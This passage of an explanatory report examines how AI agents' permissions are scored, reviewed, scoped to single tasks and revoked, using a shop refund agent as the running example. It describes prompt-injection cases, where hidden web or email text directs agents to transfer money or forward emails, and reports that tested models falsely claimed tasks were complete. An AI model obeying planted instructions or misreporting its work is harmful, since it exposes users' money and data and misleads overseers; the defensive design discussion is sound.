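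Human approval also covers less than it first seems to. Sato lets operators write gateway rules that refer to an agent's scores, and the agent then gains or loses access as the scores change, without a new decision by anyone. In one example, an agent that manages a computer network may reroute traffic covered by service agreements only if it meets four minimums and has a record of at least 20 sessions. The last two columns below apply those minimums to the scores in Sato's separate example of a booking agent:

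| Measurement | Minimum | After 30 sessions | After 45 idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Self-assessment | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Effectiveness | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.685 |
| Adaptability | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.705 |
| Precision | None | 0.93 | 0.715 |

The agent qualifies after 30 sessions. After 45 idle days it falls below three of the four minimums, and the gateway would refuse the action even though nobody has decided to reduce the agent's authority. The rule has no minimum for precision, although Sato points out that reversing changes to a network is expensive.

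Sato justifies automatic access on the grounds that these rules only open actions the credential already covers. The shop's manager could likewise decide whether the agent may ever issue refunds alone and up to what amount, and the agent's current record would determine whether it may do so this week.

### Weighing trust against risk

A tier gives an agent the same freedom whatever information it is acting on. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose a fresh calculation for each action:

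ratio = trust / risk

Trust is the product of five numbers between 0 and 1. Three describe the agent's information: the reliability of its source, the model's certainty, and whether the model reaches the same conclusion when it reasons about the question several times. The other two describe the tool the agent plans to use: whether it comes from a reliable supplier, and how likely its output is to be free of hostile instructions. Risk is the largest of three numbers, which measure how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. Using the largest means a low risk of one kind cannot offset a high risk of another.

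The system compares the ratio with two thresholds and has three possible responses:

- **Act.** If the ratio reaches the higher threshold, the agent goes ahead without asking.
- **Ask.** If the ratio lies between the thresholds, the system shows a warning and waits for the user to confirm.
- **Refuse.** If the ratio is below the lower threshold, the system blocks the action and raises an alert.

In one of the survey's examples, an advert on a web page contains hidden text that tells an agent to transfer money. Trust is 0.027, largely because the instruction comes from an unverified page. Risk is 1.0, so the ratio of trust to risk is also 0.027, below the threshold of 1.5. In another example, an agent on a phone taps the screen every 50 milliseconds to buy tickets, which could lead the ticket seller to freeze the user's account. The ratio there is 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2. The system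 blocks the rapid tapping but asks the user to confirm the transfer, so the action with the much lower ratio gets the milder response. Under Shi and colleagues' own rule, the system should have refused the transfer.

The thresholds differ between the examples, and the survey does not explain how to derive them. A threshold can also rule out an action whatever the evidence. The ticket purchase has a risk of 0.9 and trust cannot exceed 1, so the ratio of trust to risk cannot exceed 1.11. Even an agent that tapped at a human pace would miss the threshold of 1.2. Multiplying factors is also a problem because the result depends on how many the designer includes. Three factors of 0.9 give a trust of 0.73, but five give 0.59.

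### Reversibility as the anchor

Bhatia and Neuman accept the structure of this calculation but object that its threshold is uncalibrated. Calibrating it would require knowing what users really wanted, which Bhatia and Neuman argue nobody can observe. A threshold set too low lets through actions the user did not want, while one set too high causes approval fatigue.

Bhatia and Neuman propose basing risk mainly on reversibility, so that an action needs more certainty the harder it is to undo. Shi and colleagues treat reversibility as one of three factors, but Bhatia and Neuman give it priority because it determines whether a wrong action can be remedied. It is also practical because an operator can often assess it without guessing what the user wanted. For example, the shop can cancel unspent store credit, but it may never recover a refund to a card.

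The loss that remains after the shop has undone everything it can is a better basis for permissions than reversibility, which does not measure the size of the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that requires a person's approval for every irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and for any action that is too uncertain or over a spending limit. A similar rule at the shop would require the manager to approve a $3 refund. Staff can correct a wrong price on 10,000 products in a minute, but the shop might already have lost thousands of dollars on sales at that price.

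Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy recovery will make designers careless. If the system quietly reverses bad actions, a developer may let the agent act on weaker guesses to avoid interrupting users. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this effect in systems of agents. They propose counting every rollback against the agent that caused it, even if the rollback repaired all the damage. The shop should instead count the mistake itself, because penalizing rollbacks could discourage corrections, as Sato's precision score does.

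### When a review is worth its cost

For refunds, the shop can measure risk in money. Let p be the upper bound on the agent's failure rate in the relevant scope, L the loss the shop could not recover if the action is wrong, and c the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone and its true failure rate is within the bound, the expected loss is at most p × L. If a person reviews the action and catches every mistake, the shop pays only c. It should therefore ask a person when:

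p × L > c

Suppose a review takes $2 of staff time and the shop never recovers a wrong refund. The table shows the expected loss for two sizes of refund and two records (the figures are illustrative):

| Refund | Bound of 5.8% (50 checked, none wrong) | Bound of 1% (about 300 checked, none wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $2.32, so review it | $0.40, so let the agent act |
| $4,000 | $232, so review it | $40, so review it |

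Dividing c by p gives the largest refund the agent should issue alone, which is about $34 with a bound of 5.8% and $200 with a bound of 1%. The record of 412 correct refunds out of 420 has a bound of 3.4%, which gives $59, so the shop's $50 cap is reasonable. A manager can explain a cap derived this way to an auditor, whereas a rule such as "act alone above 0.87" has no comparable basis.

The result still applies only to the kinds of refund the record covers. Even if the bound for refunds of up to $50 fell to 1%, the shop could not safely raise the cap to $200 at once. Staff found 5 wrong refunds among 40 of $50 to $100, which gives a bound of about 25%. The expected loss on an $80 refund is therefore up to about $20, so a $2 review is well worth it.

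The rule also shows how much evidence a permission requires. With no failures in n cases, p is about 3/n, so the agent can act alone once n exceeds 3L/c. The agent needs about 60 checked refunds for $40 claims and about 6,000 for $4,000 claims. A shop that pays a few $4,000 refunds a year will never have that many to check, so a person should keep approving them however good the agent's record is.

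*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in a different form. An agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, which is 95% for a $40 refund (L) and a $2 review (c). The paper examines how eight models make this choice, using records of human decisions about matters such as loans and hotel bookings. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or ask when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the models overestimated their own accuracy.

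They then trained one model to work through the costs. It made the right choice almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but only about 84% of the time without that figure. The model could do the calculation easily but had trouble estimating its own accuracy. The tests used small or older models, and current ones may judge themselves better. Even so, the gateway should apply the rule using the failure rate staff have measured, so that the decision to ask does not depend on the agent's own estimate.

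### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers miss some mistakes, so a review saves at most d × p × L, where d is the share they catch. For the $40 refund with a bound of 5.8%, a $2 review pays for itself only if the manager catches at least 86% of wrong refunds. The testers in the study by Anthropic caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the review would save at most 32 cents. Skipping it would save money but wouldn't make the agent any safer. The shop should instead lower the cap or improve the check, for example by having software compare the delivery date with the courier's record.

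The catch rate may also fall as the number of requests grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and planting errors to measure how many the reviewers find. If there are too many requests, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise, the shop could follow the cost rule for every refund while the manager reads none of the requests.

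The rule also leaves out rare catastrophes, which is a more serious omission. Suppose an attacker who took over the agent could steal $50,000 in one night. After 3,000 refunds without such an attack, the upper bound on its probability is still 0.1% per refund, so the expected loss is up to $50 per refund. The agent would need about 75,000 refunds without an attack before the rule let it act alone. A limit of $1,000 a day on all refunds would reduce this danger more directly. Expected loss is also a poor guide when one event could bankrupt the shop, because the shop could not then make up the loss through savings on later reviews.

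Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. If the agent wrongly marks a parcel as lost, it may later issue a refund based on that entry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a cost per action of:

(1 − a)·c + a·h·(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one of them when errors do not spread, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The cost is lowest when a = (c − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. When h is a third of the review cost c, the simple rule would leave every action unreviewed. With the β assumed in the worked example, the best share to review is about a fifth. The exact share means little without a measured β, but the model is a good reason to keep reviewing some actions whose expected harm is below the review cost.

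Finally, the rule includes only costs that the shop can express in money. The shop would have to assign a monetary value to exposing a customer's payment history, or require approval every time. The rule also leaves out the delay for a customer who waits two days for a refund because the manager is away.

### Judging actions instead of agents

A more radical alternative is to stop scoring agents and judge each action instead. Whether a refund is right depends on whether the shop owes it and whose card it goes to, regardless of which agent proposes it or how new that agent is. An agent's good record also offers no protection if an attacker has since taken control of it.

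HUMAN Security's *AgenticTrust* (2025) announces a product for monitoring the AI agents that visit websites. It describes trust as "not a score, a label, or a rule" but as a continuing decision based on what an agent does. A year later, the company introduced a score of high, medium or low, which informs each agent's default permissions (Guhathakurta, 2026, *Evaluating AI Agent Trust*). Website owners can then decide, for instance, whether low-rated agents may create accounts.

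The two positions are compatible if the rating sets only the starting point and the agent's behaviour can override it. A website has to decide how to treat a new visitor before it has seen the visitor do anything. However, an agent can earn a high rating by proving its identity with a cryptographic key on each request, and a verified identity is weak evidence of good conduct. HUMAN says it may lower the rating if the agent then behaves maliciously.

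Action classifiers rely less on a record. The classifier that Anthropic built for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approving an action. Tool outputs are also excluded because they may contain hostile instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action.

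This design would not work unchanged in the shop, because the agent gets the delivery date from an order lookup, whose result the classifier would not see. The classifier would see the customer's complaint and the proposed $40 refund, but could not check whether the parcel was late. It would also have to treat the customer's message as a claim to check, whereas in Claude Code the user's instructions count as authorisation. The shop would need to give the classifier the courier's date and the refund policy separately.

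Some misconduct is visible only across several actions, such as an $80 refund split into two of $40. SecurityWeek, summarizing NIST's zero trust guidance, notes that judging each request separately is fast but can miss attacks that stay within a user's allowed role. Claude Code keeps a short record of blocked actions and hands control back to the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. This limits an agent that keeps trying to get around a refusal.

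A record also helps the manager interpret the classifier's decisions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and caught 83% of a small set of harmful ones. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, only about 17% of the blocked actions will be harmful. If one in 20 is harmful, the figure is about 92%. The manager needs the agent's record to know which rate is closer to the agent's own.

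The same applies to the actions the classifier allows. Suppose it handled refunds as accurately as it handled those commands. If 12 of an agent's last 50 checked refunds were wrong, about 5% of the refunds it allowed would still be wrong. The expected loss on a $40 refund would be $2.05, so a $2 review would still just pay for itself. For an agent with 8 wrong refunds out of 420, the expected loss would be 13 cents, and the agent could issue the refund without review.

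## Ending permissions when the task ends

Suppose the manager approves an $80 refund for a late parcel, which is over the agent's usual $50 limit. If the higher limit stays in force after the agent has paid the refund, the agent keeps a power that the manager meant for one customer, and an attacker who hides an instruction in the next email can use it. A safer rule ends the permission when the task ends but keeps the record of how the agent used it, because the shop needs that record to audit the refund and update the agent's score.

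When an agent finishes a refund, its permission for that task ends but its score stays the same, so ending the permission is not a penalty. Score decay, by contrast, lowers a good score while the agent is idle.

### Where standing permissions still make sense

A standing permission stays in force between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would allow one for routine, reversible work, and an agent could qualify through its reputation score, its organisation or a current safety certificate. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, they would grant access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

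A standing permission works well for drafting replies in the shop, but less well for looking up orders, because the shop can't take back a customer's address once it has been disclosed. The agent could therefore have standing access to the product pages and the refund policy, but need a separate permission for each claim to read that customer's order.

Tomašev and colleagues would also cancel an agent's active credentials if its reputation score dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious. This helps only once a monitor has noticed a problem, whereas an expiry time works even if nobody notices one.

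The notice on the manager's screen lets the agent issue late-delivery refunds of up to $50 without approval until 31 December. The shop can treat this as a rule about which permissions its software may issue without asking, rather than as a standing permission. The rule lasts until 31 December, but the agent holds a credential to pay out money only while it is working on a claim the rule covers.

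### From least privilege to permissions for one task

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Many organisations apply it by role, so everyone in the finance department, for example, gets the same access. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes this as a compromise organisations made because they could not work out permissions for each task a person did.

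In 1997, Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu proposed task-based authorization, a finer-grained approach in which permissions become active when a step of the work needs them and lapse as the work moves on. Noyan argues that agents make such control practical because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. However, that text can be vague.

Phones offer a precedent. Android 11 added the option "Only this time" to the dialog in which an app asks for access to the location, microphone or camera, according to Android Developers. CommonsWare's *Dangerous Permissions* explains that the app keeps that permission until it leaves the foreground. If Android revokes a permission while the app is running, it also ends the app's process, so the app cannot continue as if it still had access.

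Android 11 also began to reset the permissions of apps that nobody had used for a few months. In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend this to older versions of Android from December 2021. Permissions fixed by company policy are exempt, and an app that works mainly in the background can ask the user to turn the reset off.

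Both resets treat another event as a sign that the task has ended. Leaving the foreground is a reasonable sign for an app that takes a photo, but not for the shop's agent, which always works in the background. Months without use would be a poor sign for a busy agent. Android checks only whether the person uses the app, so an app that someone opens every day can keep a permission it needed only once.

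### The life of a permission

For an agent, the full cycle has seven steps:

1. The shop's software states the task, including which claim it concerns and who started it.
2. It derives the permission, meaning the tools, records and amounts the task needs.
3. It issues a short-lived credential that covers only those.
4. It detects that the task has finished or failed.
5. It revokes the credential and any others issued under it.
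6. It confirms that the old permission no longer works.
7. It updates the record with what the agent did and whether the revocation succeeded.

Working out which permissions a task needs is often the hardest step. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a post from Auth0, which sells authorization software, suggests asking a language model which tools a request needs. If a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting with the design team, the model might choose only the tool that creates calendar events. But the user may also have wanted the agent to book a room and notify the team, and Auth0 acknowledges that nobody has solved this problem. A hostile instruction in the request could also cause the model to ask for more permissions than the task needs.

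Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from Cloudflare, avoids much of this guesswork with templates. A person defines in advance what each kind of task may do. When a task starts, the software removes any permissions that the person or system behind the task doesn't have. The agent can ask for fewer permissions but not more. The shop could write a template that lets the agent read one order and issue one refund of up to $50 to the card on that order. Templates suit the shop because its claims are alike, but they would suit a personal assistant less well because its user may ask for something new every day.

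In Silverlock's design, the credential expires by the time the task ends. It works only with a secret key that the surrounding software keeps from the model, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless by itself. Renewing the credential cannot extend the task's maximum lifetime, so a series of ten-minute credentials cannot become a standing permission.

An agent's permissions can also shrink during the task. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Before the agent receives the report, the software removes the agent's access to the payment company's support desk. If the agent later follows hidden instructions in a ledger and tries to attach the full account history to a support case, the request fails. The shop could similarly stop its agent from sending emails once the agent has opened a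 customer's payment history.

Before an action, Auth0's sample code checks whether the agent may call the tool, but not whether the current task allows it. An agent with two tasks in progress could therefore use a tool in one that only the other allows. A permission left over from last week would have the same effect, and Auth0 warns that permissions persist if the software fails to delete them. The shop's gateway should check the agent, the task and the tool together.

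### When a task counts as finished

A permission can end after a fixed time, after a number of uses, or when a check confirms that the task is complete. For a refund, these compare as follows:

| The permission ends | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | Works even if the software misses the end of the task | Outlasts a quick task and cuts off a slow one |
| After one refund | Caps the loss | After a timeout, nobody may know whether the agent has used it |
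| When the payment provider confirms the refund | Follows the actual task | Stays open if the confirmation never arrives |

The shop should set all three limits and end the permission at whichever comes first. Suppose the agent issues 200 refunds a month and each takes 40 seconds. A standing permission would be open for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. Ten-minute credentials would reduce that to about 33 hours, and ending each one when its refund is complete would reduce it to just over two.

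A shorter window doesn't protect against an instruction in the email the agent is working on. The shop has to rely on the limits on the amount and the card to guard against that. Use limits protect payments better than data, because a single query can copy a whole table of customers.

The agent should not be the one to declare its task complete, because Sediqin and colleagues found false claims of completion in every model they tested. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that controls what coding agents may do. PORTICO ends a temporary permission when tests it launched itself pass, when the workflow software moves to the next stage, or when an authenticated person revokes the permission. An agent's statement that a subtask is complete neither ends nor extends the permission.

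The shop could safely let its agent hand back a permission early, since this only reduces what the agent can do. But the shop should treat the task as unfinished until another source confirms the result.

For a refund, that source is the payment provider, whose records show whether the money went out but not whether the customer was owed it. Tomašev and colleagues have the delegator verify the result before closing the task, but staff may not audit a refund for days, and the permission should not stay open until they do. The shop can revoke the permission once the provider confirms the payment, and check later whether the refund was owed. Tomašev and colleagues also allow an agent's reputation to be lowered for errors found after the task has closed.

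### One refund from request to revocation

In the timeline below, a customer asks for a refund because a $40 order arrived three days late. The payment provider stops responding halfway through. The times are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The claim arrives and the shop's software opens a task | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:01 | The gateway issues a credential that expires at 10:10 | Read this order and issue one refund of up to $50 to its card |
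| 10:00:20 | The agent confirms that the parcel was late | The same |
| 10:00:30 | The agent requests $40; the gateway reserves the one refund and sends the request with a reference number | Read this order |
| 10:01:00 | The provider has not replied, so the gateway asks it about the reference number | Read this order |
| 10:10:00 | The provider is still silent and the credential expires | Nothing |
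| 10:12:00 | The provider reports that it paid the refund at 10:00:31 | Nothing |
| 10:12:05 | The gateway tries the old credential, which fails, and finds no other credentials or jobs from the task | Nothing, now confirmed |
| 10:12:10 | The software records the refund, the timeout and the revocation, and adds the refund to those that staff may audit | Nothing |

The main danger is that the agent might pay the customer twice after the timeout. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend reserving part of a task's limit before each purchase and keeping it reserved until the outcome is known. If the manager had revoked the credential at 10:01, that would have blocked a second attempt, but it would not have cancelled the first refund or shown whether the provider had paid it.

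The provider can use the reference number to recognise a repeated request, if it supports this. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. It might split the refund into two payments of $20 or offer store credit, and neither would look like a repeat. The gateway should therefore assign the reference number itself and count every form of compensation for the claim toward the same limit.

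The gateway also needs its own read-only access to the provider so that it can check the refund's status after the agent's credential has expired. If the provider reports that it has not received the request, the software can issue a new permission with the same reference number, so that the provider can recognise the original request as a duplicate if it arrives late.

### What a careless reset leaves behind

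Revoking the agent's credential may leave other parts of the task running. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a system whose controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the original credential and sees the local process exit. A queue has already accepted a message from the task, however, so a remote worker can still carry out the action. The table lists the main leftovers to look for in the shop:

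| Leftover | Why it survives | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents' credentials | Another agent received its own credential for part of the task | List live credentials by task, then try one and expect a refusal |
| Scheduled jobs | A job or queued message runs later without the agent | Search schedulers and queues for the task's reference number |
| Copied data | Revocation stops new reads but leaves existing copies | Compare the log of reads with the files and messages the agent created |
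| Saved memory | The agent keeps notes for later tasks | Start an unrelated task and ask for the customer's address |
| "Always allow" settings | The setting belongs to the user's account or the program, not the task | Repeat the action in a new task and see whether it runs without a new permission |

The shop can cancel credentials and jobs, but it can't recall data that has already reached someone else. PORTICO leaves the agent's memory alone, so the agent may remember a file's name, but it can't open the file without a new permission. That is enough to prevent an action but not to protect privacy, because a remembered address is itself the information the shop needs to protect.

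Permission settings are easy to overlook because people don't connect them with a particular task. Auth0 warns against letting an agent inherit all of a user's access to a customer database, because the agent then keeps that access for every later task.

A reset can also remove too much. Suppose one worker program is handling refunds for two customers when the first task ends. If the shop cancels all the worker's access, it interrupts the second refund. If it leaves the access alone, the worker may keep using the first customer's permission. Zhu and Wang solve this by recording which task justifies each piece of access. The worker may continue only after the software switches it to a permission that the second task justifies by itself.

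Their check has three possible results: the old permission can no longer cause an action, something is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. If a payment provider offers no way to query, block or expire a pending request and sends no final receipt, the result must be "insufficient evidence", and the shop should pass the case to a person.

Zhu and Wang tested this on simulated tasks without real providers. An already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired its authority. The action did not go through in two runs that also added a check at the point where the receiving system accepts actions. The tests were small, but they illustrate why the shop has to confirm a revocation with the payment system, not just the agent.

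### When a correct stop leaves the user worse off

Ending a permission halfway through a task can do harm. In Bhatia and Neuman's rental case, the user's assistant must first pay a holding deposit to take the flat off the market. When the letting agency's agent then demands the user's bank history and biometric data, a security monitor stops the application, and the user loses the deposit.

Bhatia and Neuman propose that whenever the system issues a permission that has a real-world effect, it should attach a recovery action. They borrow the idea from sagas, a 1980s method that splits a long process into steps and pairs each step with an action that undoes it or makes up for it. Existing agent systems keep these actions in the overall plan. But the letting agency's agent was never part of the user's plan and receives only the permission, so the permission has to include the recovery action.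 In the shop, a permission to reserve a replacement item could include an instruction to release the item if the claim fails.

Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that this remedy would not have saved the deposit, so they would have the system consult the user before stopping. The monitor could also block only the sending of the bank history and biometric data and keep the application open, which would give the user time to negotiate with the agency.

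A recovery action also creates a permission that outlives the task. If the agent can still release reserved items after a claim closes, an attacker could use that permission to cancel genuine replacements. The action needs its own scope, such as one item and one use, and its own expiry date. When several companies take part, they have to agree on who must carry out the recovery action, a legal question that Bhatia and Neuman leave open.

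Bhatia and Neuman's worry that easy recovery will weaken earlier checks comes from economics and road safety. People who are protected from the consequences of a risk may take more of it, and some researchers argue that drivers with seat belts drive less carefully. Bhatia and Neuman concede that this effect is disputed even for drivers.

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and recovery can repair nine in ten of those mistakes, which leaves 0.2% of actions wrong and unrepaired (again, illustrative figures). The developer could relax the checks until 20% of actions were wrong before the unrepaired share reached the original 2%. But all the remaining mistakes would be impossible to repair, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, and there would be ten times as many of them as before. An operator should therefore set its limits on the error rate measured before recovery.

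### Experiments with task-scoped access

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a system called AgentSentry on a simulated Android phone. A user asked an agent to register for an app, which required a verification code from an email. The email also contained an instruction to send the user's emails to an attacker. With broad permissions, the agent obeyed. With AgentSentry, it could read emails from the expected sender but not send any, so it completed the registration and the attack failed.

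This was a single demonstration, so it can't show how often AgentSentry would stop an attack or block legitimate work. The permission's narrow scope stopped the attack in the middle of the task, before the permission was revoked, so the demonstration also can't show whether revoking it helps.

Noyan measured how much access task-level scoping removes, compared with a system that gives every task every permission. The study used written tasks for an imaginary company with six departments, and weighted the riskiest of 15 permissions three times as heavily as the safest. On 100 test tasks, limits for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%.

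However, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure counts these losses as improvements, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a set level of precision, but no version did both. In a comparison of the predicting models alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. However, it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

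Santos-Grueiro came closest to testing revocation. Coding agents received the same permissions at the same moments under two systems, only one of which, PORTICO, revoked them afterwards. The agents completed all ten runs under both systems. When they tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. In six further cases, a hostile instruction told a model to misuse an expired permission to change files, alter code history or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded without revocation, and PORTICO blocked all six. The results show that revocation works, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse a leftover permission, because the experiment made them attempt reuse.

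Agents also completed fewer tasks under tighter control. On 37 coding tasks, each attempted five times, they completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference partly to permissions that were too narrow. In a supplementary test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with revocation and all 42 without it. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents did not ask for new ones. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three tasks both with and without revocation. Revocation may therefore hinder stronger models less, but three tasks are too few to be sure.

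### Whether resets mean more prompts

If every permission ends with its task, people might have to approve a new one each time, and approval fatigue would make them less careful. Noyan's results suggest that this risk is real, since an agent that asked for help whenever it lacked a permission would interrupt someone in 23 of every 100 tasks. Auth0 also concedes that narrow scopes can require constant re-authorization, while broad ones bring back the excess access that scopes were supposed to remove.

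The software can issue a new permission for each task without asking anyone. With Silverlock's templates, the manager approves the rule for small late-delivery refunds once and reviews it when it expires. The shop's 200 refunds a month would involve 200 separate permissions and no prompts. The number of templates depends on how many kinds of task there are, not on how often the agent does them. People would approve new or changed templates and a few high-risk actions, such as the $80 refund.

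One approval can also cover several actions. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold and grouping related operations into one request. The manager's approval of the $80 refund could cover the payment, a note on the order and an email to the customer. An "always allow" button would save as many prompts, but it usually sets no maximum amount or end date.

Templates need revision as the work changes. Silverlock proposes using the activity log to find permissions that many successful tasks never used, and refusals that repeatedly caused legitimate work to fail. The software then suggests a narrower or wider template, and a person decides whether to adopt it for future tasks. Counts alone are a poor guide, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a rarely used permission may be essential for recovering from a failure. Before widening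 the refund template, the manager should read some of the refused claims and check whether the customers were owed the money.

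## Passing scores between agents and companies

The shop's support agent could pass a refund claim to a claims agent, which compares the delivery dates and passes the payment to a payment agent. This is a delegation chain, a series of agents in which each hands part of a task to the next. Under the principle of least privilege, each handover grants only the permissions the next agent needs for its part of the task, so an attacker who takes over one agent gains only those permissions.

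Tomašev and colleagues suggest credentials that each holder can restrict further before passing them on. A credential might let an agent read only one folder, and that agent could then limit the next one to a single file. They note that MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to narrow access like this, so the shop's gateway would have to enforce the limits.

They also point out that an agent can be good at a job and still judge other agents poorly. They therefore suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on, and an outside check on the transfer where necessary. For the shop, a fixed list of agents that may receive a claim would probably be enough.

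The permissions for one late-delivery claim might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Agent | Permission for this claim | Score | Its own tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Read the customer's orders and refund up to $50 | 84 | Trusted |
| Claims agent | Read this order and refund up to $50 to its card | 62 | Supervised |
| Payment agent | Send one $40 refund to that card | 94 | Autonomous |

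AWS gives a delegated action the lowest tier in the chain. The $40 payment is therefore in the supervised tier, and a person has to approve it if the shop treats refunds as high-risk. If the gateway checked only the payment agent's tier, the claims agent could avoid approval by asking a more trusted agent to send the money.

The rule can be too strict. If the shop added an agent to translate customers' messages, that agent would start on probation, and the gateway would block every refund that began with a translated message. Some caution makes sense because a mistranslation could cause a wrong refund, but a person could approve those refunds until the translator has its own record.

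### Why the lowest tier is not the chain's reliability

If each of the three agents does its part correctly 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all three succeed in about 86% of cases (0.95³). Out of 200 refunds a month, about 29 would involve at least one failure, compared with 10 for a single agent. With ten such agents, all would succeed only 60% of the time. The lowest tier among the agents doesn't reflect this, because adding another agent in the same tier leaves it unchanged.

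The agents' failures may not be independent, especially if they run on the same model and misread the same claims. If each agent fails on 5% of claims, the chain succeeds 95% of the time when all three fail on the same claims and 85% of the time when their failures never overlap. A chain can also do better than its individual agents if one of them catches another's mistakes. The shop can't tell from the agents' separate scores which of these applies, so it should treat the chain as a scope of its own and check a sample of refunds that passed through all three.

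Tomašev and colleagues also propose that each agent check the work it receives. The claims agent would verify the payment and give the support agent a signed statement that it had done so. Responsibility would follow the same path, so the support agent's operator would hold the claims agent's operator responsible for a payment error. But a signature doesn't prove that the claims agent checked the payment carefully, and *Trust Between AI Agents* found that capable models check a teammate less when it has a good record.

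Nobody can expect the customer or the manager to audit every agent in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose contractual stopping points, where an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, the company that runs the agent would have to accept the liability.

### A bare score at a company boundary

The lowest-tier rule assumes that each tier has the same meaning throughout the chain. If another firm runs the claims agent, its "trusted" tier may have a different threshold and be based on different evidence.

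Bhatia and Neuman argue that permissions survive a move between companies but judgments don't. A credential for one refund of up to $40 means the same at either end. But suppose a customer's personal assistant asks the shop to cancel an order and attaches a score of 0.87, its estimate that the customer wants this. The conversation behind the estimate stays with the assistant, which leaves the shop with three options:

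- It can believe the number, and so accept a judgment made by standards it doesn't know.
- It can rebuild the judgment, which is expensive and often impossible without the customer's original words.
- It can demand the evidence, which would expose a private conversation.

They conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver trusts it naively. Engineers tend to treat a number as fact, whereas without a score the shop knows it has to judge for itself. For example, the shop might ask customers to confirm a cancellation unless the score is at least 0.80. If only 70% of the requests scored 0.87 match what customers want, the shop will wrongly cancel 30 of every 100 such orders, when without a score it would have asked all 100 customers.

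The shop does not have to trust the score naively. For a few months, it could keep asking customers for confirmation and record how often they agree when the score is 0.87. It would then know how far to trust a 0.87 from that assistant, much as the participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI. It would have to repeat this for every assistant, and probably for every new version. For important orders, it is simpler to keep asking the customer.

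The argument rests on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. Bhatia and Neuman extend the theory from information to judgments. Because the assistant forms its estimate under different norms from those the shop acts under, Bhatia and Neuman see no reason why the estimate should still hold. They add that different companies can share a setting. Two shops that sell similar goods may have more in common than a shop and a personal assistant.

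### Testing the stronger claim

Bhatia and Neuman conjecture that passing dynamic trust between companies without the underlying data may be impossible in principle. They propose sending a cryptographic summary of the evidence with the score, or dropping the score if no such summary is possible.

The conjecture is most plausible for the scores they mainly discuss, which estimate what one user wants from one action. An agent's record is easier to summarise. If the shop signs a statement that staff checked 420 randomly chosen late-delivery refunds and found 8 wrong, another shop can understand it without reading any customer's messages. The statement reveals little more than how many refunds the shop checks. Companies can therefore use signed counts for each scope to pass on at least some trust without sharing private data. These counts could go into the credential portfolios that Tomašev and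 colleagues propose.

Counts still depend on who makes them. The other shop can't tell from "8 wrong" whether staff were strict or whether the sample was random. An auditor could inspect the records in confidence. A cryptographic proof could show, without revealing the records, that the count follows from a signed set of them, but it could not show that the records are true.

*TrustChain Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes computing trust from a ledger in which both parties record each interaction. This makes later tampering detectable, but it would not stop two companies from agreeing to record refunds that never happened.

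### Competing score providers

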